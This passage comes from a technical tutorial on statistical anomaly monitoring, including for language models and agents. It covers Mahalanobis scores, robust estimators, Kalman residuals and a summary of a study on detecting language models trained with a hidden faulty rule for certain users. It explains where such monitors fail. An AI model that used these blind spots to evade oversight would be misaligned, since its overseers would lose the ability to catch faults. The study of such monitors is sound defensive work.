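| 10,240 | 1,024 | 1,138 | 2.5 |
| 102,400 | 1,024 | 1,034 | 0.2 |
| 1,024,000 | 1,024 | 1,025 | 0.02 |

With two reference inputs per feature, a chi-squared threshold would flag almost every new normal input. Image researchers can usually ignore this problem because they have over a million training images, but an operator with a few thousand reference prompts can't. Setting the threshold from held-out scores corrects the false-alarm rate but doesn't improve the covariance estimate.

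Shrinkage, which pulls the estimated matrix towards a simpler one, reduces the problem. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) scales each feature vector to length 1, then adds 0.00001 to every diagonal entry of V. This guarantees that the inverse exists and stops any direction from having a weight above 100,000. Shrinkage also makes the score less sensitive in directions where the features vary little. In the two-dimensional example, adding 0.1 to the diagonal would cut B's squared distance from 20 to 10, but A's only from 4.2 to 4.0.

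### Testing the two assumptions

In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) asked why the score works well on some image classifiers and badly on others that are just as accurate. They tested the assumptions that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and that every class has the same covariance matrix.

Their main measure is easy to misread because it treats normal inputs as the positive class. They set the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95% of normal images, which fixes the false-alarm rate at 5% per image. Their "false-positive rate" is the share of anomalous images that the monitor accepts as normal. This equals 1 minus the detection rate, so "miss rate" is a clearer name.

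The normal images came from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The main anomalous set was NINCO, whose compilers checked that its pictures show none of those classes. SwinV2-B classified 87.1% of ImageNet pictures correctly, but the Mahalanobis score missed 58.2% of the NINCO pictures. With a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches), accuracy was lower, at 84.5%, but the score missed only 31.3%. This transformer was trained with augreg, a recipe that combines data augmentation with regularisation.

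Müller and Hein checked the Gaussian assumption by sampling artificial features from the fitted Gaussians and comparing their norms with those of the real features. For SwinV2-B, the artificial norms barely varied, while the real norms had heavy tails and differed a lot between and within classes. For the augreg model, the real norms behaved roughly as Gaussian theory predicts.

They also used quantile plots, which plot a sample's sorted values against the values a standard Gaussian would give at the same ranks. Points from Gaussian data fall on a straight line, and points from heavy-tailed data bend away from it at both ends. The plots for SwinV2-B and DeiT3, another transformer, bent strongly away from the line, while the plot for the augreg model stayed close to it.

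A test of the shared-covariance assumption compared each class's variance in a random direction with the pooled variance. The squared relative difference averaged 0.26 for SwinV2-B, 0.24 for DeiT3 and 0.05 for the augreg model. Taking the square root of these averages shows that a typical class's variance differs from the pooled variance by about 50% in SwinV2-B and 22% in the augreg model.

These failures affected the scores. In SwinV2-B, which has 1,024-dimensional features, images whose features had a large norm got high anomaly scores and those with a small norm got low ones, whether or not the images were normal. Many of the anomalous NINCO images had small norms and passed as normal. When Müller and Hein enlarged the features of anomalous images, detection improved, and when they shrank them, it got worse. They trace the correlation between norm and score to the large differences in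 average norm between classes. Using one standard deviation for both database lookups and web searches causes the same problem.

The correlation also explains why Mahalanobis monitors sometimes accept a completely black picture as a normal photograph. Such pictures produce weak activations, so they have small norms and low scores.

### Scaling features to unit length

Their remedy is to divide every feature vector by its norm, both when fitting the means and covariance and when scoring new inputs:

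ẑ = z/‖z‖

This scaling discards the norm and keeps only the direction. For SwinV2-B, the miss rate on NINCO fell from 58.2% to 31.3%, the same as the augreg model's rate without scaling. The variance measure fell from 0.26 to 0.12, and the quantile plots moved closer to the straight line. On 17 kinds of simple synthetic images, SwinV2-B had a miss rate of 10% or more for ten kinds with the original score and for none with the scaled version.

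The effect on false alarms was smaller. At a false-alarm rate of 5% per image, the original score flagged normal pictures from 634 of the 1,000 classes, and the scaled score from 728. ImageNet's validation set has 50 pictures per class, so if every picture had a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 923 classes would have at least one. Müller and Hein take 1,000 as the ideal, which is slightly too strict. The scaled score is still well below 923, so its false alarms remain concentrated in some classes.

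Müller and Hein then compared the two versions on 44 models, averaging the miss rate over five sets of anomalous images. Scaling reduced the average from 42.5% to 34.9% and helped 41 of the models. The average improvement was 7.6 points, or about 6.6 without one unusual model whose rate fell from 95.5% to 44.5%. Two of the three models that got worse were augreg transformers. The base-size one, whose features already looked Gaussian, went from 25.7% to 28.3%, apparently because the norm carried useful information that scaling removed.

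Other variants change the score rather than the features. The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the reference data, so an input counts as anomalous only if its distance from every class is large relative to its distance from the reference data as a whole. It averaged 41.8% over the 44 models, or 38.9% with scaled features. Kim and Yoon add the variance of the distances to the classes, because normal images tend to be close to one class and far from the others, while anomalous images are more evenly distant. They report improvements over the earlier Mahalanobis scores on all three benchmarks.

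### Later tests of the method

Independent tests support the method but suggest smaller gains. Janiak and colleagues tested 12 vision transformers on the same five sets of anomalous images and found that scaling lowered the average miss rate from 37.2% to 36.0%. It helped ten models, several only slightly, and made two worse, one of which went from 35.7% to 38.7%.

The choice of models probably explains much of the gap between 1.2 and 7.6 points. Müller and Hein's 44 models included many non-transformers that gained a lot. But for a DeiT3 model pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, Müller and Hein reported an improvement of 7.3 points and Janiak and colleagues reported 2.0, so differences in model version or implementation may also matter.

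Janiak and colleagues also tested alternatives to unit length by dividing each vector by its norm raised to a power β, where β = 0 leaves the vector unchanged and β = 1 gives it unit length. The best β varied widely between models and between anomalous sets, and was sometimes negative, which exaggerates differences in norm. Choosing β for each model by a rule that uses only normal data gave an average miss rate of 35.3%, slightly lower than always using β = 1.

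Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, built a harder test from pictures that were in ImageNet's own validation set by mistake. Annotators confirmed that 655 of them showed something outside the 1,000 classes. These pictures went through the same collection process as the normal ones, so a monitor can't pick them out by their style. The miss rates at 95% acceptance of normal images were:

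| Model | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, unit-length features |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 91.0% | 82.3% |
| SwinV2-B | 84.6% | 76.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 79.7% | 70.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 75.6% | 68.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 69.2% | 69.0% |
| DINOv2-g/14 | 69.9% | 70.1% |
| EVA02-L | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| DINOv3-7B | 93.0% | 74.8% |

The average fell from 78.7% to 72.1%, close to the improvement Müller and Hein reported. With 655 pictures, each rate has a standard error of up to about two points, so the 0.2-point changes for ViT-B/16 and DINOv2 are too small to distinguish from sampling error. Even the best result across all 21 scores and eight models still missed 64.4% of the pictures.

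In all three studies, results depended heavily on the model. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) found the same with smaller networks, where the ranking of detectors correlated with how tightly and evenly the classes cluster. An operator who updates a model should therefore retest the monitor, even if the new model is better at its task.

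### Very large channels in language models

Kaul and colleagues measured a few extreme channels in language models, also known as outlier dimensions, which affect both the distance and its remedy. They are a different problem from the heavy tails in SwinV2-B, because a channel can have far larger activations than its neighbours and still be perfectly Gaussian across inputs.

In exact arithmetic, the Mahalanobis distance adjusts for the scale of each channel. Shrinkage breaks this property because the constant it adds to the diagonal of the covariance matrix may be tiny compared with the variance of a large channel but much larger than the variance of a small one. It is safer to divide each channel by its standard deviation before adding the constant.

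Scaling to unit length is riskier. If one channel is always close to 1,000 and 4,000 others have values of about 1, the norm is √(1,000² + 4,000), or about 1,002, almost all of it from the one large channel. If an input doubled all 4,000 ordinary channels, the norm would only rise to 1,008. Dividing by it would leave those channels almost twice their normal size, so the shared variation that scaling is meant to remove would remain. Centring and standardising the channels first would avoid this. Müller and Hein's results come from image classifiers, so they don't show whether unit length helps on language models.

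Kaul and colleagues found the most extreme channels at the first token, so a single Gaussian fitted to every token would mix two different populations. A monitor can leave out the first token or fit a separate Gaussian to it.

### Language models with a faulty rule for some users

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, directly tested distance scores on language models in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025). It trained models to answer correctly when the prompt named someone like "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule when it named someone like "Bob". The monitor had to detect when a model switched to the faulty rule, without having seen an example of it.

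They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on a range of simple question sets. There were 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The reference data, which they call the trusted set, contained only Alice-like prompts, with four of the names and the easiest quarter of the questions. The test set contained both kinds of prompt, with twelve other names of each kind and the hardest quarter of the questions. The monitor therefore had to flag the faulty rule without flagging prompts just because their questions were harder or their names unfamiliar.

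An earlier version of the task used only one name of each kind, so a monitor could do well just by detecting that the name wasn't Alice. Adding names lowered the Mahalanobis score's AUROC on Mistral, or left it unchanged, for every task except modular addition.

The Mahalanobis score on activations had an average AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama, but its AUROC varied widely between tasks. The table gives the mean over all the detectors that Johnston and colleagues tried on each model.

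| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 |
| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.890 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.804 | 0.524 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.736 | 0.529 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.528 |

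Detectors did well on arithmetic with both models, but were often no better than chance on Llama's other tasks. Some of these failures occurred because Llama never properly learned the faulty rule for hemispheres, science questions or sentence implication, so there was little to detect. The science questions also had a severe flaw, since the right answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. Llama did learn the faulty rule for city populations and sentiment, but on populations even the best detector, picked after seeing the results, reached only 0.581.

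No detector worked across all the models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such methods may serve as weak detectors in low-stakes settings, but that high-stakes uses need better detectors and tests.

The scores were also only loosely related to wrong answers. The faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer, and on Mistral the Mahalanobis score separated the two kinds of prompt slightly better in those cases (AUROC 0.828) than when the rule gave a wrong answer (0.790). This suggests that the score responded to the change of context or mode at least as much as to the error. The AUROC figures also don't show how many false alarms the harder questions and new names would have caused at a threshold set on the trusted data.

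### Separation or Gaussian form

If heavy tails had caused the failures, a method without the Gaussian assumption should have succeeded where the Mahalanobis score failed. Johnston and colleagues tried one, the local outlier factor, which compares the density of the reference data around a new input with the density around its nearest neighbours. Its average AUROC was slightly higher, at 0.846 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama. But the two methods' AUROCs had a correlation of 0.97, so they tended to do well or poorly in the same cases.

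Each data point in that correlation is a detector trained on one task at one layer of a model. The correlation shows that the two methods performed well on the same tasks and layers, but doesn't prove that they flagged the same prompts. A third method, which counted learned features that had never been active on the trusted data, had a correlation of 0.99 with the Mahalanobis score.

What did predict success was how far apart the two kinds of prompt were in the model's activations. Johnston and colleagues measured this as

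S = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² / tr(V)

where μ_A and μ_B are the average activations for Alice-like and Bob-like prompts, and tr(V) is the variance of both kinds together, summed over all channels. No Mahalanobis detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1, apart from those for the flawed science questions.

Perfectly Gaussian activations would give a similar pattern. Both models have 4,096 channels. Suppose their activations are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, and anomalous prompts differ only by a shift in the mean. The shift adds 4,096 × S to the average squared distance, while the squared distance of a normal prompt has a standard deviation of √(2 × 4,096), or about 91.

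| S | AUROC of the Mahalanobis score | AUROC of a probe that knows the direction of the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | 0.62 | above 0.999 |
| 0.1 | 0.999 | above 0.999 |

At S = 0.01 the Gaussian assumption holds exactly, but the distance score is still poor because it adds up the noise from all 4,096 directions, while the shift lies along only one. A probe trained on examples of the faulty rule could ignore the other directions and separate the prompts almost perfectly. A monitor trained only on normal prompts has no information about which direction matters.

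Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the calculation is only a rough guide. A shift too small to affect S could still be easy to detect if it lay in a direction where activations vary little, like input B in the two-dimensional example. Johnston and colleagues' plots contain no such case.

They also tried detectors that could use the unlabelled test data to look for directions in which those data varied more than the trusted set. One of these averaged an AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama, well above the plain Mahalanobis score. This fits the idea that finding the right direction was the main difficulty. However, two other methods with the same access did little or no better than the plain score on Mistral.

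In these experiments, detection therefore seems to be limited more by how well the activations separate normal from anomalous inputs than by the Gaussian form. But the local outlier factor also uses distances over all the channels, so it shares the Mahalanobis score's weakness in high dimensions, and the agreement between the two can't rule out a better method without the Gaussian assumption. Johnston and colleagues also tested detectors based on the estimated effects of changing parts of the network. The results of these detectors had a correlation of only 0.60 with those of the Mahalanobis score, and in some cases they did modestly better than chance where the activation-based detectors did not. The form does matter in image classifiers, where rescaling the same SwinV2-B features nearly halved the miss rate.

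Rozumnyi and colleagues' results on images resemble those for the probe that is given the direction. With models that compare pictures with text, the best scores based only on the 1,000 normal class names missed 77.8% of the anomalous pictures on average. Adding the correct names of the anomalous objects cut the miss rate to 13.8%, while adding a general list of other words cut it only to 74.6%. The models could recognise most of the objects, but only when given the right names, which an operator facing an unforeseen fault doesn't have.

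## Estimating normal behaviour from contaminated data

Most of the calculations so far assumed that the reference data contained only normal behaviour, but real reference data are often contaminated. A month of an agent's logs may include runs in which a tool was failing, or flagged cases that reviewers wrongly dismissed. A few such cases can distort the estimated mean and standard deviation so badly that the monitor no longer flags them.

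Suppose ten tool calls took 10, 11, 9, 10, 12, 8, 10, 11, 9 and 50 seconds, and the operator uses all ten as reference data. The mean is 14 and the standard deviation is 12.7, so the 50-second call is only (50 − 14)/12.7 = 2.83 standard deviations above the mean, and the three-sigma rule misses it. Without that call, the mean would be 10 and the standard deviation 1.2, and 50 seconds would be 33 standard deviations above the mean.

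The rule would have missed a slower call too. In a sample of n readings, no reading can lie more than (n − 1)/√n sample standard deviations from the sample mean. For ten readings, that limit is 2.85. A call of 5,000 seconds would raise the standard deviation almost in proportion and still score 2.85. No score can exceed 3 with fewer than 11 readings.

### Masking and swamping

Outliers can distort an ordinary fit so much that they no longer stand out from it (masking) or that normal observations look anomalous (swamping), as Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017) describe in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*. A simulated example in *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference* (2026) shows both effects in an ordinary regression and neither in a robust one.

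More data do not cure masking if the outliers form a cluster. Measure distances in standard deviations of the normal readings, and suppose a share ε of the reference data has the same spread but lies a distance D away. The cluster moves the mean by εD and raises the variance from 1 to 1 + ε(1 − ε)D². The centre of the cluster then scores

(1 − ε)D / √(1 + ε(1 − ε)D²)

which is always below √((1 − ε)/ε). If 10% of the data are in the cluster, that limit is exactly 3, so the three-sigma rule can't flag the cluster's centre at any distance or sample size. At 5% the limit is 4.4, but the centre still escapes if it is less than 4.35 standard deviations away. Simulations with heavier-tailed data in *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) also found that masking was worse when the large values were close together.

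### Breakdown point and influence

A minority of extreme or corrupted values cannot move a robust estimator far. An estimator's breakdown point is the smallest share of the data that must be replaced to push the estimate arbitrarily far from its original value. For the mean and standard deviation of n readings, it is 1/n, because one bad reading is enough. For the median it is about 50%, the highest possible value, since beyond that the bad readings would be the majority.

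The influence function describes what a very small amount of contamination does. If T is an estimator, F is the distribution of the data and δ_x is a distribution with all its probability at x, then

IF(x) = limit of [T((1 − ε)F + εδ_x) − T(F)]/ε as ε approaches 0

The influence function at a reading x is x − μ for the mean, which grows without limit as x moves away from μ. For the median of Gaussian data, its size is at most about 1.25 standard deviations, however extreme x is. If 1% of readings lie 100 standard deviations above the rest, the mean moves by one standard deviation and the median by about 0.013 standard deviations.

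### Robust estimates for a single score

The median absolute deviation, or MAD, is a robust substitute for the standard deviation. For the ten tool calls, it takes four steps:

1. Find the median, which is 10.
2. Compute each reading's absolute distance from the median. In order of size, these are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 40.
3. Take the median of those distances, which is 1.
4. Multiply by 1.4826 to get 1.48.

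The last step, multiplying by 1.4826, puts the MAD on the same scale as a standard deviation, because half of a Gaussian distribution lies within 0.6745 standard deviations of its centre and 1/0.6745 = 1.4826. The 50-second call is 40 seconds from the median, so dividing by the scaled MAD gives it a score of 40/1.48 = 27.

The MAD also has a breakdown point of about 50%, but this only means that the estimate stays finite below that level of contamination. If 10% of the reference scores are far above the rest, and the rest are Gaussian, a threshold of the median plus three scaled MADs is 3.6 true standard deviations above the true mean, which is tolerable. With 40% contamination, the threshold is 9.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the monitor will miss most real faults.

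The median is also wasteful on clean data because it depends mostly on the readings near the middle. In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber proposed a compromise between the mean and the median, now known as Huber's M-estimator. The mean minimises the sum of squared residuals, so one large residual can dominate. The median minimises the sum of absolute residuals. Huber's loss function is quadratic for small residuals and linear for large ones:

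ρ(r) = r²/2 if |r| ≤ c

ρ(r) = c|r| − c²/2 if |r| > c

Here r = (x − μ)/s, where s is a robust estimate of the spread, such as the scaled MAD. The estimate of μ is the value that minimises the sum of ρ(r) over all readings. A common choice is c = 1.345, which makes the estimate's variance only about 5% higher than the mean's on Gaussian data.

Minimising the loss gives a weighted mean in which each reading has weight 1 if |r| ≤ c and c/|r| otherwise. Since the weights depend on μ, the calculation starts from the median and repeats until μ stops changing. In the example, the 50-second call starts with a weight of 0.05. The estimate is 10.22 after one round and settles at 10.25. If the call had taken 5,000 seconds, the estimate would be the same, because the call's weight would fall as its distance rose. Rousseeuw and Hubert also describe Tukey's bisquare function, which reduces the weight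 to zero beyond a cutoff and would remove the slow call's effect.

Winsorising replaces values beyond a limit with the limit, whereas trimming removes them. If the limit is three scaled MADs above the median, the 50-second call is replaced with 14.4 seconds and the mean falls to 10.4. The limit has to be robust, because a limit three standard deviations above the mean would be 52.1 seconds and leave the slow call unchanged.

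### Median-of-means

Median-of-means is useful when the data are clean but heavy-tailed. It splits the readings into k blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages, so one extreme reading can distort only one block's average. Splitting the ten calls into consecutive pairs gives averages of 10.5, 9.5, 10, 10.5 and 29.5, with a median of 10.5.

If single readings have standard deviation σ, the average of a block of n/k readings has standard deviation σ√(k/n). By Chebyshev's inequality, each block average misses the true mean by more than 2σ√(k/n) with probability at most 1/4. The median of the block averages can miss by that much only if at least half of them do. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that a count of independent events is far from its expected value, therefore shows that the median misses by that much with probability at most e^(−k/8).

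With 111 blocks, the probability that median-of-means errs by more than 2σ√(111/n), or about 21σ/√n, is below one in a million. For the ordinary mean, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only 1,000σ/√n at the same probability. If the operator accepts a 5% chance of a larger error, median-of-means needs 24 blocks and guarantees 9.8σ/√n, which is worse than the ordinary mean's 4.5σ/√n. Median-of-means is therefore most useful when the operator needs near certainty and can't assume light tails. If the readings are Gaussian, the ordinary mean errs by more than 4.9σ/√n only once in a million samples, so splitting the data gains nothing.

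### The minimum covariance determinant

A monitor with several variables needs a robust covariance matrix as well as a robust centre, or outliers will mask themselves in its Mahalanobis distances. The minimum covariance determinant, or MCD, finds the most tightly packed majority of the data and ignores the rest. *The Cellwise Minimum Covariance Determinant Estimator* (2022) credits the method to papers that Rousseeuw published in 1984 and 1985. It works as follows:

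1. Choose h, the number of observations to keep out of n.
2. Among all subsets of h observations, find the one whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. The determinant is proportional to the squared volume of the ellipsoid that describes the subset's spread.
3. Use the mean of that subset as the centre.
4. Multiply the subset's covariance matrix by a correction factor, because the innermost observations vary less than normal data as a whole.
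5. Compute the Mahalanobis distance of every observation from this centre, using the corrected matrix.

With d variables, the subset size h must be at least (n + d + 1)/2, rounded down. *Detection and treatment of outliers for multivariate robust loss reserving* (2022), which applies the method to insurance claims, explains that a smaller subset might not represent the data. The breakdown point is (n − h + 1)/n, so keeping 750 of 1,000 observations protects against about 25% contamination. Rousseeuw and Hubert recommend keeping about 75% of the observations unless the operator expects more contamination, because a larger subset gives a more precise estimate.

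The body and brain weights of 28 animal species illustrate the minimum covariance determinant (MCD) method. Three of the species are dinosaurs, which have heavy bodies and small brains. An ellipse drawn from the ordinary covariance matrix to contain 97.5% of normal points stretches towards the dinosaurs, so they end up near its edge. All three lie far outside the ellipse drawn using the MCD.

Even with 28 species, there are over 37 million subsets of 15, so the FastMCD algorithm does not try them all. It starts from a small random subset, computes its mean and covariance matrix, keeps the h observations closest to that mean in Mahalanobis distance, and repeats the calculation on those observations. The determinant of the covariance matrix never rises between rounds, but the search can stop at a subset that does not have the lowest determinant, so the algorithm tries many starting subsets.

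The MCD works best with more than five observations per variable, and Rousseeuw and Hubert advise using other methods above about 20 variables. A language model with 4,096 channels is far outside this range. One option is a regularised MCD, which mixes the subset's covariance matrix with a simpler one, much like the shrinkage described earlier.

Having many channels creates a further problem if errors affect single channels instead of whole observations. If each of 4,096 channels has an independent 0.1% chance of a corrupted value, only 0.999⁴⁰⁹⁶, or 1.7%, of observations will be free of corruption, so there is no clean majority, which the MCD requires. The cellwise version of the MCD addresses this by treating individual values, not whole observations, as possible outliers.

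### Why coordinate-wise medians fail in high dimension

Taking the median of each channel separately is fast and has a breakdown point of about 50%, but small errors in thousands of channels can add up to a large one. Suppose normal activations are Gaussian in 4,096 channels, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and 10% of the reference data are corrupted points with a value of 1 in every channel. No single value is unusual, and each corrupted point is √4,096 = 64 from the true centre, about as far as a normal point.

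Because the corrupted points all lie in the same direction, they move the mean by 0.1 in every channel, a total distance of 0.1 × 64 = 6.4. The coordinate-wise median moves even further. In each channel, the half of the values below the median must all come from the clean 90% of the data, so the median rises to 0.14, for a total distance of 8.9. If a monitor uses the median as its centre, with the true covariance matrix and a chi-squared threshold three standard deviations above the expected squared distance, its false-alarm rate per input rises from about 0.16% to 2%.

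*Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (Anderson and Phillips, 2025) explains that the ordinary mean and the usual generalisations of the median can have errors on the order of η√d, where η is the corrupted share of the data and d is the number of dimensions. Estimators that avoid this growth have existed for decades, but computing them takes time exponential in d.

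Two papers in 2016 found fast alternatives. One was by Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*. Their filter relies on the fact that a small group of points can move the mean a long way only by adding a lot of variance in some direction. In the example, the corrupted points raise the variance along their shared direction from 1 to about 370, although no single channel looks unusual. When the normal data have variance 1 in every direction, the filter works as follows:

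1. Compute the covariance matrix and find the direction with the most variance.
2. If that variance is close to 1, return the mean of the remaining points.
3. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies along that direction and remove the most distant points, if there are more of them than a Gaussian would produce.
4. Return to the first step.

The error then depends on the corrupted share η but not on the dimension. It is on the order of η√log(1/η). For 10% corruption, this is 0.15 times a constant, compared with 8.9 for the coordinate-wise median in the example.

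Ignoring constants, these guarantees require about d/η² observations, or 410,000 for d = 4,096 channels and η = 10% corruption. If the covariance matrix is also unknown, estimating the whole Gaussian requires about d²/η², or 1.7 billion. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) reduced the requirement to this level from the same researchers' original analysis, which needed a number proportional to d³.

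Anderson and Phillips tested these methods with far fewer observations. One obstacle was that the filter could treat sampling error as corruption. With as many observations as dimensions, sampling error alone makes the largest variance in clean Gaussian data about (1 + √(d/n))² = 4. A standard implementation that allows for 10% corruption treats any variance above 1.69 as a sign of corruption, so it would start deleting good data. Anderson and Phillips added a term that depends on √(d/n) to this limit. With this change, several methods came close to the accuracy of averaging only the uncorrupted points. The best was quantum entropy scoring, which scores points using many high-variance directions at once.

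They also report improving on the ordinary mean for language-model embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's content), though these data were harder than the synthetic Gaussians. Most of their synthetic tests assumed a known covariance matrix, so the results are stronger evidence for robust estimates of the centre than for robust Mahalanobis distances.

### Evidence from model activations

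The filter assumes equal variance in every direction, but the outlier dimensions described earlier break that assumption in language models. Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, measured these dimensions' share of the variance in the last layer of eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. On average, the largest dimension carried 9% of the total variance (range 1% to 17%), and the top five together carried 19% (range 4% to 31%). If the variances were equal, each dimension would carry roughly 0.1% or less. The filter would therefore flag these dimensions as evidence of corruption, so an operator would first have to rescale the activations using data known to be clean.

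Chakraborty and colleagues then winsorised the five largest dimensions at three standard deviations and recalculated two measures of how evenly the variance is spread. Neither measure's ranking of the eight models changed. This is weak evidence that monitors can ignore outlier dimensions. Winsorising a Gaussian variable at three standard deviations lowers its variance by only 0.5%, so a dimension that varies widely on all inputs still dominates the variance. The test could detect only the effect of rare extreme values within those dimensions, and a ranking of eight models is a coarse measure of that effect.

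*Intrinsic Structure* (Dhor and Chen, 2026) tested median-of-means more directly. Dhor and Chen transformed a model's activations, fitted a separate linear map from one layer to the next on each half of the data, and measured how much the eigenvalues of the two maps disagreed. They estimated the matrices behind the fit using either ordinary averages or median-of-means with 24 blocks, across eight combinations of model, layer and transformation.

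Median-of-means and ordinary averages gave practically the same results in seven of the eight cases. The exception was layer 18 of Qwen3-8B-Base, where the transformed activations had an excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus the Gaussian value of 3) of 50.7. Using ten times as much data there reduced the disagreement by about 55% with median-of-means and 49% with ordinary averages. One case can't establish how heavy the tails must be before median-of-means helps, but the pattern fits the theory.

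The transformation explains at least one of the null results. In GPT-2 small, the raw activations had slightly heavy tails, but the transformed ones had an excess kurtosis of only 0.19. An operator deciding whether to use a robust average should check the tails of the quantity the monitor averages, since the raw activations may be misleading.

### Rare tasks, lost precision and the tail

A robust estimator can't distinguish a fault from a rare but legitimate kind of task. Suppose 90% of an agent's runs are database queries that take about 20 steps, and 10% are data migrations that take about 60, both with a standard deviation of 3. A threshold based on the median and scaled MAD is about 31 steps, so every migration raises an alarm. A threshold based on the ordinary mean and standard deviation is about 61 steps, which allows most migrations but misses a query that runs for 45 steps. If the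 60-step runs were faults, neither threshold would change, but the robust one would be right.

The operator therefore has to find out what the excluded cases are. Rousseeuw and Hubert recommend investigating outliers instead of simply deleting them, since they may belong to a different population. If the migrations are legitimate, they need their own reference data, just as lookups and searches have separate standards.

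Robust estimates are also less precise on clean Gaussian data. The median needs about 157 readings to be as precise as the mean from 100 readings, and the MAD needs about 270 to match the standard deviation from 100. Heavy tails can reverse this. For the Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, the mean needs 162 readings to match the median from 100.

The most serious limit is that the right threshold depends on the distribution of the data. The MAD describes the middle half of the data, and multiplying it by 1.4826 gives the standard deviation only if the data are Gaussian. *Automatic Anomaly Detection in the Cloud Via Statistical Learning* (2017) notes that other distributions need other factors. The table applies the three-sigma rule to clean scores from earlier examples, first with the ordinary estimates and then with the robust ones.

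| Distribution of normal scores | False-alarm rate per score, mean and standard deviation | False-alarm rate per score, median and scaled MAD |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 1.4% | 4.2% |
| Exponential call times | 1.8% | 5.9% |
| Judge grades, 80% of them equal to 1 | 3% | 20% |

Robust estimation raises the false-alarm rate in every row but the first. Extreme but normal scores inflate the ordinary standard deviation, which raises the threshold and partly compensates for the heavy tail. The MAD removes that compensation, and correcting its scale factor for the Student-t distribution would only bring the rate back to 1.4%. More than half of the judge's grades are identical, so the MAD is zero and every grade above 1 raises an alarm. An operator can compute the score from robust estimates but still needs held-out normal scores to set the threshold.

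## Residual tests: comparing observation with prediction

In a residual test, the monitor predicts each observation from what the operator already knows about the case, then tests the residual (the observation minus the prediction) instead of the observation itself. The 60-step data migrations in the last example would stop looking anomalous if the monitor predicted 60 steps for migrations and 20 for queries.

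### What the prediction removes

Suppose a model call takes 1 second plus half a second for every thousand tokens generated, with Gaussian noise that has a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds. If output lengths are spread evenly from 0 to 10,000 tokens, call durations average 3.5 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.46 seconds, nearly all of it due to length. A three-sigma limit on the raw duration is 7.9 seconds, which practically no normal call reaches. A call that generates 1,000 tokens should take 1.5 seconds. If it takes 3.0 seconds, its duration is below average, but its residual is 1.5 seconds, or 7.5 standard deviations of the noise.

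Agents' token use varies even more between tasks. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) recorded an average of 771,200 tokens per run when GPT-5.4 answered questions about long documents, and 50,600 when it answered knowledge questions. A run of 200,000 tokens would be about four times the average for knowledge questions, but only about a quarter of the average for questions about long documents.

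Knowing the task doesn't remove all the variation, though. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that the most expensive runs of a coding problem generally cost about twice as much as the cheapest runs of the same problem. So even a perfect forecast for each problem would leave a wide residual, and a run that used 50% more tokens than expected would not be unusual.

### The Kalman filter in one dimension

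Some causes change over time and can't be looked up. The time a database needs for a call depends on its load, which the operator may not see. Engineers usually handle such cases with the Kalman filter, which estimates a hidden quantity from noisy readings. Let x_t be the underlying call time and y_t the measured one:

x_t = x_(t−1) + d_t, where d_t has mean 0 and variance Q = 0.01

y_t = x_t + v_t, where v_t has mean 0 and variance R = 0.20

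The filter carries an estimate of x and the variance P of that estimate's error. Suppose they are 2.0 seconds and 0.04. Each new call then takes the filter through four steps:

1. **Predict.** The best guess for the next call is still 2.0 seconds. The load may have changed, so the variance rises to 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05.
2. **Observe.** The call takes 2.9 seconds.
3. **Form the residual.** It is r = 2.9 − 2.0 = 0.9 seconds. Its expected variance is S = 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25, so its standard deviation is 0.5 seconds.
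4. **Update.** The filter moves its estimate by a fraction K = 0.05/0.25 = 0.2 of the residual, to 2.18 seconds. The variance falls to (1 − 0.2) × 0.05 = 0.04, and the cycle starts again.

The fraction K is called the gain. With several hidden quantities and sensors, the same steps use vectors and matrices. The prediction can also include known inputs, such as the length of a query.

If the model is right and all the noise is Gaussian, the residuals are independent and Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance S. The raw call times are not independent, because a busy database slows many calls in a row. The filter therefore removes a known cause of variation and also restores independence, which is one of the three-sigma rule's assumptions.

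### The chi-squared test

The usual test squares the residual and divides by its expected variance:

q_t = r_t²/S

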